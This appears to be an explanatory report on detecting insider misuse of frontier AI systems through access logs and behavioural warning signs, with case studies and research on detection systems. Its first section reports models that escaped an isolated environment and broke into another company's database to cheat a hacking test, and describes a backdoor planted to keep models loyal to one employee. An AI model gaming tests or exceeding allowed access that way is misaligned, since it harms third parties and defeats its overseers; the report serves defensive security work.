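# Detecting insider misuse of frontier AI systems through warning signs

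## Insider misuse of AI systems and what a warning sign is

Insider misuse of an AI system occurs when someone with authorised access deliberately uses or alters the system for a purpose that the organisation has not authorised or could not lawfully authorise. The concern is mainly about frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build these systems and usually use them internally before anyone else can. Security staff try to detect misuse through warning signs, such as an odd request in an access log or a change in a colleague's behaviour. Governments and businesses have watched for such signs for decades, but AI companies have published little about whether the same methods work for them.

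An insider is a person who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses similar wording but also counts people with knowledge of an organisation's resources. Insiders therefore include former employees, contractors and the outside testers to whom an AI company gives early access. A hacker who breaks in from outside is not an insider but may recruit one.

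### Three forms of misuse

The simplest form of insider misuse is using an AI system for an unauthorised purpose without changing the system itself. For example, an engineer who has access to an unreleased model for debugging might ask it to find exploitable flaws in the software of a company whose shares he has bet against.

An insider can also alter a system without approval. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apollo Research, describes an employee who subtly changes the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that passes to later generations of the model and keeps them loyal to the employee. Changing a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before every request, takes far less skill. xAI's Grok 3 reportedly ran for a time with a system prompt that included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or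 Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

A group may also reserve a system's abilities for itself. For example, four executives might keep the full version of a new model, tell the board and their own researchers that the training run had disappointing results, and use the model to trade on their own account. Stix and colleagues expect little or no meaningful oversight when only the leadership, or only the chief executive, has access to a new system. The most extreme case is using such a system to seize political power, which the literature calls an AI-enabled coup.

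The example of the executives shows why the definition includes purposes that an organisation "could not lawfully authorise". Executives can authorise almost anything inside their own company, so a test based only on permission would never catch them. Limiting a model to a few users does not prove misuse. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and withheld it from general sale because, it said, wide access would speed up cyberattacks. Anthropic announced the model and its reason for restricting it, whereas the executives in the example hide their model from a board that is entitled to know about it and use it for private gain.

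### What falls outside the term

Insider misuse is different from theft of a model. A thief copies the weights, the long lists of numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough computers can run. As Delaney and colleagues point out, this takes the model out of the developer's control entirely, and the thief can then strip out its safety training. Misuse happens on the company's own machines, so it can leave traces in the company's records if someone keeps them. These traces may be less conspicuous than those of theft, because a thief has to move very large files while a misuser may only type a question.

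Careless use also falls outside this report's definition of insider misuse, although the older literature on insider threats includes it. CISA's *Insider Threats 101* (2024) covers complacent and unintentional acts alongside malicious ones. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) finds that US government definitions are similarly broad, covering harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". Figures from programmes built on those definitions therefore count spies together with employees who sent a file to the wrong address, and a reader who wants to know about deliberate misuse has to separate them. That can be hard to do from records alone, because a researcher who opens the wrong version of a model by mistake leaves the same log entry as one who chose it on purpose.

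An AI system can also act against instructions without a human directing it. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models running without guardrails had cheated on a test of their hacking ability. The models escaped from an isolated environment and broke into a database holding the answers at another company, Hugging Face. Pistillo and colleagues argue that government agencies should treat such models as insiders, because a model deployed inside an agency has authorised access and can do damage with it. They consider this risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk human staff pose.

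That argument is strong for containment, since an organisation can monitor a model and withdraw its permissions much as it would a person's. It is less useful for warning signs, because a model has no debts or quarrel with its manager, and signs of that kind don't apply to it. The word "insider" is better kept for people. The two problems do overlap in practice, because AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) may work under an employee's account. An investigator who finds a strange command in the log has to establish whether the employee asked for it.

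### Why internal deployment raises the stakes

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that develops it, often before public release. It gives insiders a head start, which has varied in length. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks, though OpenAI's own staff may have had it longer. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, so for six weeks only people to whom Anthropic had given access could use or misuse it.

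Insiders may also have access to model versions that the public never gets. One example is a helpful-only model, which lacks the public version's refusals and so complies with harmful requests too. Companies can have good reasons to make these models. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic gave participants in a virology trial a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview to measure how much it could help with laboratory protocols when it didn't refuse requests. A tester with that version doesn't need to trick the model into answering.

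How a company deploys a model internally matters as much as the model itself. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists three ways in which internal systems differ from public ones: their configuration, their privileged access, and the high-stakes work that companies give them. An internal model may be able to read the company's code, start training runs and access the pipelines that test other models for safety. Someone who can steer the model gains the same access. IAPS's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* judges the industry's current security likely insufficient against advanced threats, and Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 places "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of ASL-3, one of the company's own security standards.

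How much an insider gains depends on how much better the internal model is than publicly available ones. If public models were nearly as good and only a few weeks behind, an unreleased model would offer a misuser little, and the helpful-only versions would be the main worry. Delaney and colleagues therefore want companies to compare how much internal and public models help with weapons or cyberattacks. They observed in April 2026 that the period when models are available only internally had been getting shorter.

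Reports from the end of 2026 suggest otherwise. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources for the news site Axios. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which relays the story, the unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that staff have debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. All of this reporting traces back to Axios and its unnamed sources, so the size of the capability gap remains uncertain.

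Some researchers had expected the trend toward keeping models internal. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) on whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected public deployment. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes countering the trend with a rule that no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had had access to it for at least 90 days. Patel aims to make AI development safer in general, but the rule would also limit how long insiders have a model to themselves.

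Outsiders can check little of this. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes a "continued lack of visibility" for policymakers and the public. Transformer surveyed three US state laws on the subject in July 2026, and only California's SB 53 was in force. It requires the largest developers to report regularly on risks from internal use, but the reports go privately to a state office and the law sets no minimum content. Better rules might not make this information public either. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies describe their insider defences only in a confidential annex for regulators, because a published description would show a malicious insider what to avoid. Four companies gave the evaluation organisation METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but METR was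 assessing the risk of AI agents misbehaving by themselves, not the risk of insiders misusing them.

### What makes a sign a warning sign

An indicator is an observable sign that is more common among people who misuse a system than among those who do not. In a shop, for example, cutting the security tag off a coat is an indicator of shoplifting, because some thieves do it and honest customers almost never do. Carrying a bag is not an indicator, because nearly every honest customer carries one too. A shop owner who reviewed last year's thefts would find a bag in almost every one, but a guard still couldn't use bags to decide whom to watch.

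A person misusing an AI company's models may well prefer to work at night, but researchers also start long experiments at all hours. If researchers are online at night as often as misusers are, night work is not a useful warning sign. Other signs present the same difficulty, because everyone being monitored has permission to be there. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Mika Aalto, chief executive of the security company Hoxhunt, describes the search for insiders as one for "needles in boxes of needles".

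Warning signs can be access-based or behavioural. Access-based signs appear in records of what a person opened, ran, asked for or changed. Behavioural signs appear in a person's conduct, statements or circumstances.

The shop example also helps explain how to measure the performance of a sign, or a checklist of signs. The base rate is the share of all customers who steal. Sensitivity is the share of thieves whom the guard stops, and specificity is the share of honest customers whom he leaves alone. A false alarm is when he stops an honest customer. A guard who stops everybody has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, so neither figure means much without the other. When thieves are very rare, even a careful guard may stop more honest customers than thieves, because honest customers vastly outnumber them. A false alarm in the shop delays a customer by a minute, but one in a company can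 put a loyal employee under investigation.

### How few cases are public

Hardly any cases of insider misuse of a frontier AI system are public, and the closest one is ambiguous. According to an April 2026 Bloomberg report, summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a handful of people in a private chat group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and according to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used that person's credentials. The group guessed the model's location using information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company. It kept using the model, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication of activity beyond the vendor's environment.

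The contractor was an insider, but the rest of the group were outsiders. Their use of the model was unauthorised, though the motive seems to have been closer to curiosity than to harm. The account depends on one person familiar with the matter, who supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration. Many people may count as insiders. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at those companies probably had access.

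Other incidents involve AI companies and insiders but not the misuse of a model. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). That is a dispute about information. OpenAI also fired an employee over an alleged listening device in an executive conference room (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI fires Saudi employee accused of planting a bug*), which appears to be a dispute about information too.

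This list may be short because misuse is rare, because companies fail to notice it, or because they notice and keep quiet, and outsiders cannot tell which. Nobody can therefore state a base rate for frontier AI companies, or work out from real cases what share of misusers a given checklist would catch. Most of the evidence on warning signs comes from people who betrayed governments, defrauded employers or looked through hospital records without cause, and some of it applies less well to AI companies. For example, nurses seldom have reason to open the file of a patient they are not treating, but a researcher whose job is to test a helpful-only model for dangerous abilities types the same requests that a misuser would.

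## Warning signs in access records and system use

When an employee sends a request to an AI model on the company's computers, the company can record who sent it, when, which version of the model answered and what the exchange contained. Security staff looking for misuse usually start with these records because they cover everyone and don't depend on a colleague reporting a concern. A single entry is rarely enough to identify misuse, since a request for help with a software exploit is routine from one employee and alarming from another. Staff therefore spend most of their effort deciding what to compare an entry with.

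### Records an AI developer can hold

AI companies have published little about what they log internally or who reads the logs. One of the more detailed descriptions is in the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer charged with stealing files. According to the indictment, Google logged file transfers, badge scans, the network addresses employees logged in from, and two-factor authentication. Automated tools and human analysts regularly checked this data. If an employee's account connected from one place while their badge opened a door somewhere else, the security team received an "Impossible Location Signal".

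Other developers may have nobody assigned to look for insider threats, even if they follow ordinary good practice in the industry. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND framework for protecting the techniques behind AI models, describes five levels of security. The first two correspond to ordinary good practice, and insider-threat programmes first appear at the third.

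The table gives an invented example of an unusual entry for each main kind of record.

| Record | Unusual entry | Common innocent explanation | What the record cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | A member of the billing team opens a helpful-only model | A manager lent her to a testing project, or she picked the wrong item from a menu | Whether she chose it on purpose |
| Account | One account is active in two distant cities within an hour | An automated job runs under the employee's name while he travels | Who was at the keyboard, or whether an AI agent issued the command |
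| Volume of use | An engineer's requests rise tenfold in a week | A deadline, or a script that repeats the same test | What the requests were for |
| Content of requests | A translation specialist asks for flaws in a bank's software | A customer reported a bug, or she was curious | What she did with the answer |
| Documents an internal assistant retrieved | Papers about an unannounced model reach someone outside the project | The assistant pulled in files he never asked for | Whether he read them |
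| Permission changes | An administrator gives himself access to a restricted model for one hour | An urgent repair | Whether a manager approved it in conversation |
| Edits to prompts or training | Someone changes a live system prompt without a reviewer | A quick fix for a harmful answer | How the edit changes the model's behaviour |

The model and version recorded in an access log are most informative when few people have a reason to use that version. For example, a seventh name stands out in the log of a helpful-only model that six people test, but one more name would mean very little if 600 people had access.

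Account records are useful for detecting misuse only if the company can tie each action to a person, which can be difficult. Maloof and Stephens (2007), in *elicit*, tested a detection system on a large corporate network and could link only about 15% of recorded events directly to a logged-in user. They attributed many of the rest to whoever had been active on the same machine shortly before and after. About 29% of events still could not be attributed to anyone, though most of these came from 25 machines running automated processes. An AI developer whose staff run agents and scheduled experiments could face a similar problem.

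Usage volume is easy to record and reveals little about anyone's private business, but it is better for detecting theft than misuse. An engineer looking for a flaw in one company's software may need only an afternoon of questions, which would barely raise their request count.

The content of requests indicates a person's purpose better than any other record, but it is also the most intrusive record. A full archive would contain unreleased research and employees' personal questions, so it would need guarding too. Maloof and Stephens faced a milder version of this problem. Privacy concerns kept them from collecting traffic to or from the internet, and an intermediary replaced employees' names with pseudonyms before the researchers saw any data.

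Unlike the other records, permission changes and edits can reveal someone altering a system as well as using it. They are also much rarer than requests, so a reviewer may be able to read every one. A system prompt is ordinary text, so a reviewer can often see what a new sentence in it is meant to do. Changes to training data are much harder to check. One change may affect millions of examples, and even a reviewer who knows which ones changed may not know what the model will learn from them. Testing the model afterwards could help, but a tester would have to know roughly what to look for.

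### Assistants that search company documents

Some companies give staff an AI assistant that searches internal documents and answers questions about them. Before such tools, an employee who wanted to learn about a secret project had to know it existed, guess which folder held the papers and read through them. Companies often grant wider permissions than people need, partly because employees complain immediately when they can't open a file but don't complain about having too much access. Many files were safe only because nobody outside the team knew where they were.

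An AI assistant can draw on files that an employee has permission to open but would never have found. For example, an engineer might ask which customers have early access to the next model, and the assistant could put together an answer from a contract, a meeting note and a chat thread.

However, the engineer has now typed out what he wants to know. If he had opened the three documents himself, the log would contain three file names and an investigator would have to guess what interested him. Searches made up only about 1% of the events that Maloof and Stephens collected on the corporate network, but those that were out of character for the user also helped to expose several of the staged insiders.

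The record is useful only if the company stores each question together with the documents the assistant retrieved. Some assistants run every search from their own account, which has broad permissions. The file server then lists the assistant as the reader of every document, and only the assistant's own log connects a document to the person who asked. Investigators also have to interpret the list of documents carefully, because the assistant selects whatever seems relevant and may retrieve a sensitive file in response to a loosely worded question.

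### Three comparisons

Ordinary security tools look mainly for broken rules, such as an attempt to open a forbidden folder. An insider who stays within his permissions can go unnoticed, according to *Malicious Insiders’ Information Search and Collection Indicators from UAM* by MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. Security staff therefore need some idea of what normal use looks like, based on the person's past activity, the activity of colleagues in the same role, or what the task requires.

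Comparing people's activity with their own past activity can reveal a sudden change. One of Maloof and Stephens's detectors found the largest number of documents a user had opened in any 15 minutes of the period under review. It then used the user's earlier activity to estimate the probability of such a number, and raised an alert if that probability was very low. This approach tends to flag people who have just changed jobs or started a new project. It also fails when someone has misused a system from the beginning, because the misuse is then part of what looks normal.

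A comparison with colleagues avoids that problem if the colleagues are honest. A simple measure of how far someone is from the peer group is:

**z = (x − m) / s**

Here x is the person's figure, m is the peers' average, and s is the standard deviation of the peers' figures, which measures how widely they spread around that average.

Suppose eight researchers test models for dangerous abilities, and in one week they send a helpful-only model 20, 40, 40, 40, 50, 50, 70 and 90 requests. The average is 50. Squaring each researcher's difference from 50, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 20. A ninth researcher sent 130 requests in the same week. Her score is (130 − 50) / 20 = 4, so she is four standard deviations above her peers' average.

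If an employee sends about 130 requests to a model in one week, far more than anyone else in her group, a reviewer still can't tell why from the count alone. Her own records might show that she has sent about that many every week for a year, so nothing has changed. Her assignment might be to repeat a laboratory question 130 times to see how often the model answers correctly, which would explain the number. But if her assignment that week was to write image captions, even ten requests to that model would need explaining, although ten is below the group's average.

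In a small group, one person's activity can also greatly change another's score. If the colleague who sent 90 requests had sent 250 instead, the average would rise to 70 and the standard deviation to about 69. The ninth researcher's score would fall from 4 to 0.9, although she had done nothing differently. AI companies will often have peer groups this small, because only a handful of people may have access to an unreleased model. If several of them are misusing the model together, their behaviour becomes part of the norm against which each of them is compared.

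The best standard for judging the activity of people with authorised access is their task, because it helps show whether they had a reason to do what they did. *Detecting Malicious Insiders in Military Networks* recommends combining records of activity with knowledge of the user's role and of how much the information matters to the organisation's mission. But companies rarely write down tasks in enough detail. If an AI developer recorded who is testing which model, for which risk and between which dates, it could match many alarming requests to an approved test. Research seldom follows a plan closely, though, so a rule that flagged every departure would constantly flag good researchers.

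### A test on a corporate network

Maloof and Stephens used all three comparisons in ELICIT, a system for finding breaches of need-to-know. Need-to-know is the principle that people should open only the information their work requires, even if their permissions allow more. ELICIT had no direct record of what each employee was working on, so it approximated this from their job descriptions, departments, projects and the people they emailed.

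The researchers collected 284 days of network traffic and turned it into more than 91 million events generated by more than 3,900 users, who did things such as read, print or search for a document. They then wrote 76 detectors, each based on a hypothesis about what malicious insiders do. One raised an alert when a search contained any of 13 sensitive terms, such as "proprietary". Another flagged people who took an excessive share of their documents from colleagues outside their own circle.

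Innocent habits can look like warning signs, as a detector for the use of distant printers shows. It was based on the idea that a person printing papers unrelated to his job might choose a printer away from colleagues who would notice. Over six weeks, employees printed 34,279 documents, about 95% of them on their own floor. A small cluster went to printers four floors away, but five people from one department had sent nearly all of it. The researchers thought those people might simply have been printing to a lab.

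ELICIT combined alerts through a Bayesian network, a method for updating a probability as evidence comes in, because counting them would have treated them all as equally serious. Three experts who had worked on real insider cases estimated how likely malicious and innocent users were to engage in each behavior. From these estimates and the detectors' false-alarm rates, ELICIT calculated the probability that a user was malicious and flagged anyone above 0.5.

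A red team, staff who acted out misuse with permission, wrote scenarios based on real cases such as that of CIA officer Aldrich Ames. In one, a system administrator collected financial reports. In another, a disgruntled employee gathered sensitive documents before leaving. The red team carried out eight runs of five scenarios on the live network. An intermediary inserted the recorded activity into the data one run at a time and told the researchers only which month to examine. The researchers discarded two runs because a configuration error had kept the activity from reaching the sensors.

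In the six remaining runs, the insiders were active on 19 days in total, and ELICIT flagged them on 16 of those, or 84%. On 15 of the 16 days, the insider had the highest or second-highest score in the organisation. ELICIT also flagged an average of 23 innocent users a day out of about 1,550, or 1.5%. Whether a company could accept that many false alarms depends on how rare real misuse is.

ELICIT never caught an employee who took software from an internal repository, because its detectors concentrated on documents and none covered that server. It also missed the financial snooper on the first day of one run, when he browsed a single system and set off only two detectors. He set off 22 on the second day, when he looked more widely. An insider who asks an AI model a few well-chosen questions may also set off few detectors.

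Administrative staff made up 10% of users but 39% of ELICIT's false alarms, because their jobs involved a lot of activity across departmental boundaries, which ELICIT was designed to detect. At an AI company, safety testers or the people who maintain its computing systems might trigger similar false alarms, since they have good reasons to work with many restricted models.

The 84% figure applies to days and rests on six runs by a handful of people. The red team kept their staged activity separate from their ordinary work so that the intermediary could insert and remove it cleanly, whereas a real insider may mix the two. The researchers also treated all existing activity on the network as innocent, so they would have counted any real insider among those 23 people a day as a false alarm.

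### Does intention show in the records?

ELICIT's insiders had both a bad purpose and an unusual subject, so the test can't show whether a bad purpose alone leaves detectable signs. A MITRE experiment addressed this by giving people similar searches to do for different reasons. *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets* (Caputo, Maloof and Stephens) describes this line of research, and *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness* (Caputo, Stephens and colleagues, 2009) gives the design and results of what appears to be the same experiment.

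The researchers recruited 61 MITRE employees and hid the study's real purpose by telling them they were testing software against keystroke logging. They randomly assigned each person a malicious or an innocent role and asked everyone to imagine being short of money. Participants in the malicious role had accepted a better-paid job that required them to bring inside information about a sensitive contract. Those in the innocent role were researching a topic for a prominent team and could earn a promotion by doing it well. Participants had ten hours over seven days to search for information on a monitored laptop and submit their findings on a CD. The person running the sessions didn't know the hypotheses either.

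Participants in the malicious role tended to run more searches, download as much as they could and hand over whole documents. Those in the innocent role gathered less material and spent time organising and summarising it. The malicious group handed in an average of 375 megabytes, compared with 69 for the innocent group. Caputo and colleagues called the two patterns "grab and go" and "synthesize and organize".

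Because the roles were assigned at random, the difference probably comes from the role rather than the kind of person in it. It is less clear that malice caused it. A person taking material to a new employer has little reason to summarise it first, while someone hoping for a promotion wants to hand in something polished. An honest employee collecting files for an audit might also take them without summarising them. The participants were also acting, and because they used a separate laptop, the study couldn't capture how people mix misuse with their normal work. The researchers acknowledged that designs like this one limit how far the findings generalise.

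The finding may apply best to someone using an AI assistant to gather company documents. It is much less clear what "grab and go" would mean for someone who wants a model to write malicious code, since the model does the synthesising. No comparable experiment on the misuse of a frontier model appears to be public.

MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) describes a larger and more realistic experiment from 2021, in which 150 employees searched for, collected and sent out internal information on a live corporate network. One group believed they were helping a government customer, and another believed they were sending the material to a competitor. A third group had the same malicious role as the second but also had deep expertise in cyber attack and defence. Sensors recorded each person during the week of the task and the weeks before and after it. MITRE reports that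 it found useful combinations of indicators, but that anomaly detection, which flags whatever is statistically unusual, was "not helpful for detecting insider risk".

That conclusion seems to conflict with ELICIT, many of whose detectors looked for anomalies. The two may be compatible, because ELICIT combined anomalies with other evidence about each person's work, while MITRE may have been judging anomaly detection alone. MITRE's summary gives no detection rates, so the size of the disagreement is hard to judge. Both studies suggest that a high score on one measure, such as the 4 in the example above, is a weak reason to suspect anyone.

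### Which records mattered in known cases

Of the well-known cases, the changes to Grok's system prompt come closest to insider misuse of a frontier AI system. In February 2025, users who asked Grok for its instructions found a line protecting Musk and Trump from accusations of misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten review and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

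xAI could evidently date the May edit almost to the minute, so the record existed. In both incidents, though, the public noticed the problem from Grok's answers. A review of every prompt edit before it took effect would probably have caught both changes, since each was a short instruction in plain English. Outsiders have only xAI's word that nobody in authority approved them. xAI did not publicly name the people responsible, and no criminal charges over either change are known.

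The US National Security Agency (NSA) is a closer parallel to misusing an AI system by asking it questions, because NSA analysts type queries into systems that hold other people's communications. In a September 2013 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the agency's inspector general, George Ellard, listed 12 substantiated cases of deliberate misuse since the start of 2003. In one, a member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access. A routine audit of queries found the searches four days later. He had no past activity for comparison, so the audit had to rely on whether his work gave him a reason to search for those addresses.

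Another employee had monitored the phone numbers of several foreign women for years. He was discovered after one of the women told a colleague she suspected he was listening to her calls. The agency learned of several other cases because the employees admitted them. The audits clearly caught some misuse, but the 12 cases are only those the agency learned of and confirmed. The letter describes resignations, lost pay or rank, and referrals to the Department of Justice, but no convictions.

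Ali Alzabarah was one of two Twitter employees accused of helping Saudi Arabia in 2014 and 2015. His job was to keep the company's systems running, which gave him no reason to look up users' private details. According to the FBI's 2019 complaint, he accessed the data of more than 6,000 accounts in about six months. Either the volume of his access or its mismatch with his job would have flagged him.

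Ahmad Abouammo managed media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa, a role that gave him a tool for retrieving users' private data, as Collins (2026) explained on SCOTUSblog. Prosecutors said he passed on information about two Saudi dissidents for a $42,000 watch and two payments of $100,000. Looking up a few accounts in his own region would have been much harder to distinguish from his normal work.

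Alzabarah left the United States in 2015, and no trial has been reported. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. An appeals court upheld the conviction but ordered a judge to reconsider his sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee's Saudi Spying Case* (2025). He left prison in June 2025. A year later, the Supreme Court threw out his conviction for obstructing the investigation because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. The ruling did not affect his other convictions, including those for fraud and acting as an unregistered foreign agent, according to The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*.

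Linwei Ding's case shows in unusual detail how an AI company used its records, though it concerns stolen files rather than the misuse of a model. Ding developed software for Google's AI data centres and had permission to read the documents he took. According to the US Department of Justice, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Google first questioned him on 8 December 2023, after detecting a later upload he had made from China. He said he wanted the files as evidence of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted them.

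Google discovered the earlier uploads three weeks later. It searched Ding's network history after learning, on about 29 December, that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of his own company. Investigators also checked camera footage against his badge records, which showed him in his US office on three days when he was in China because a colleague had been scanning his badge for him.

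According to trial evidence summarised in the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer after Google had questioned him and less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. If Google had searched his earlier transfers on 8 December, it might have stopped him from making that copy.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV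 Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

*The prince of insiders*, a study of how insiders steal intellectual property, argues that organisations should look at sequences of events rather than at outright anomalies. In Ding's case, the sequence included uploading files, being offered the job of chief technology officer at a Chinese start-up, spending months in China, starting his own company, and uploading more files. Google's logs could capture the uploads, but the job offer and the new company were outside his work, and he didn't tell Google about either.

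## Warning signs in a person's behaviour and circumstances

Google's badge records showed Linwei Ding in the office while he was in China, but the colleague who scanned his badge knew he was away. Security staff use behavioural signs to catch what such records miss. Nearly all the research on these signs concerns spies, leakers, saboteurs and fraudsters in governments and ordinary businesses. No study of these signs at a frontier AI company appears to be public.

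### The critical path

The critical-path model is the best-known account of how a trusted employee comes to harm an employer. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article by Shaw and Sellers in a CIA journal, drew the model from past cases of espionage, leaks, sabotage and workplace violence. It has four elements, which tend to build up in roughly this order: personal predispositions, stressors, concerning behaviour, and a response from the organisation that makes matters worse. Maya, an invented engineer at an AI company, can illustrate them.

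Predispositions are traits or past events that a person brings to the job. They include psychiatric conditions and alcohol problems that affect judgement, difficulty getting along with others, past rule-breaking, and ties to people with hostile or competing interests. John Walker, who later spied for the Soviet Union, joined the US military after a judge offered it as an alternative to jail for burglary. Maya's previous employer once reprimanded her for running a personal project on its servers, and she takes criticism badly. Many good engineers fit that description, and Shaw and Sellers accept that only a small minority of people with such traits ever harm their organisation.

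Stressors are events that put these weak points under pressure. Maya's father falls ill and she pays for his care. Her manager then gives a project she started to another team. Shaw and Sellers cite an analysis in which 78% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor review, before they contacted a foreign government, and 92% had one before they handed over information. The second figure may be higher partly because more time had passed, since almost anyone who stays in a job long enough gets a poor review or falls out with someone.

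Concerning behaviour is conduct that other people can see, such as unexplained absences, arguments and security violations. For example, an employee might start missing meetings, tell a colleague that the company owes her, and ask for access to a helpful-only model that her new project doesn't need.

An organisation can make matters worse by doing too little or by acting too harshly, and Maya's manager does both. He ignores her missed meetings for three months, then gives her a final warning in front of her team, and nobody withdraws her access to the model. That night she asks it to find flaws in a payment company's software so that she can sell them. Shaw and Sellers describe a real chief information officer who lost his job for monitoring executives' communications and attacked the company's systems several years later. He blamed the rude and angry way security staff had treated him, though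 he had an obvious reason to blame somebody else. Dismissal does not guarantee safety. In one study of critical infrastructure, dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of the sabotage incidents.

Maya's case could have ended harmlessly at several points. If her manager had asked about the first missed meeting, he might have learned of her father's illness, arranged leave and made sure she got credit for her project. Whoever handled her access request could have asked what she needed the model for and turned her down. She might also have stayed angry for a few months and then taken another job, without anyone intervening. A colleague watching her in the second month would have seen the same signs in every case.

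Little research exists on what takes people off the path. The model's developers suggest that a supportive supervisor who also sets limits, a new relationship, or treatment for addiction may help. But in *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, Shaw warns security managers not to assume that an employee in therapy is no longer a risk, because therapy failed to prevent many past cases.

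### Has anyone shown that the model predicts misuse?

The critical path fits many past cases, but that doesn't show it can identify future ones. Shaw and Sellers wrote that the ability to predict who would act was "not well established". They also claimed that normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts. That claim is hard to test, because an analyst who already knows what someone did can usually find something abnormal in their past.

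The US Department of Defense considered using the model to decide whom to hire. In *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) reviewed the literature and interviewed nine experts on whether the department should screen all applicants for predispositions. The preface describes the model as "a descriptive framework rather than a predictive model". They found solid evidence that predispositions are related to insider attacks, but judged screening everyone premature because studies with psychological data were rare and often assessed people after the event, and because applicants had an incentive to misrepresent themselves. They recommended starting with the riskiest jobs and assessing employees again when colleagues or supervisors raise concerns.

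The developers have since turned the model into a score. Shaw describes software that takes an analyst about two hours per case, and a shorter index he produced with the psychologist Mark Lenzenweger that takes about 20 minutes. The two scores correlate closely, but this does not show that either can detect misuse, because two versions of the same assessment should agree anyway.

A pilot study the developers reported in 2022 comes closer to a real test. People with a clean record scored 14.8 on average, people referred for investigation 27.0, and known offenders 51.7, which is the order the model predicts. But investigators look for debts, drinking and quarrels in an offender's life that nobody looks for in an ordinary employee's, and the score largely adds up whatever the analyst finds. Offenders could therefore score higher even if their lives had been no more troubled than anyone else's.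 The developers called the results preliminary and gave no sample sizes with the averages.

Shaw and Sellers also acknowledged that the model is based on people who got caught and may miss someone who gives few outward signs. Their example was Ana Montes, a US defence intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba. Yet they had earlier used Montes to illustrate concerning behaviour, because she reportedly walked out of an urgent Pentagon meeting during a crisis and alienated colleagues. Using her to illustrate both visible signs and their absence suggests that an assessment depends heavily on how the analyst interprets the file.

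Many innocent people would also score points. The developers note that about one in ten Americans has a personality disorder. If an AI company's staff resembled the general population, about 200 people in a company of 2,000 would have one.

Other researchers compared 30 malicious insiders with 30 benign ones. Antisocial and avoidant personality traits and disruptive mood distinguished the two groups, and people who were both narcissistic and disgruntled tended to be in the malicious group. This supports part of the model, but 60 people are too few to show how much weight each trait deserves.

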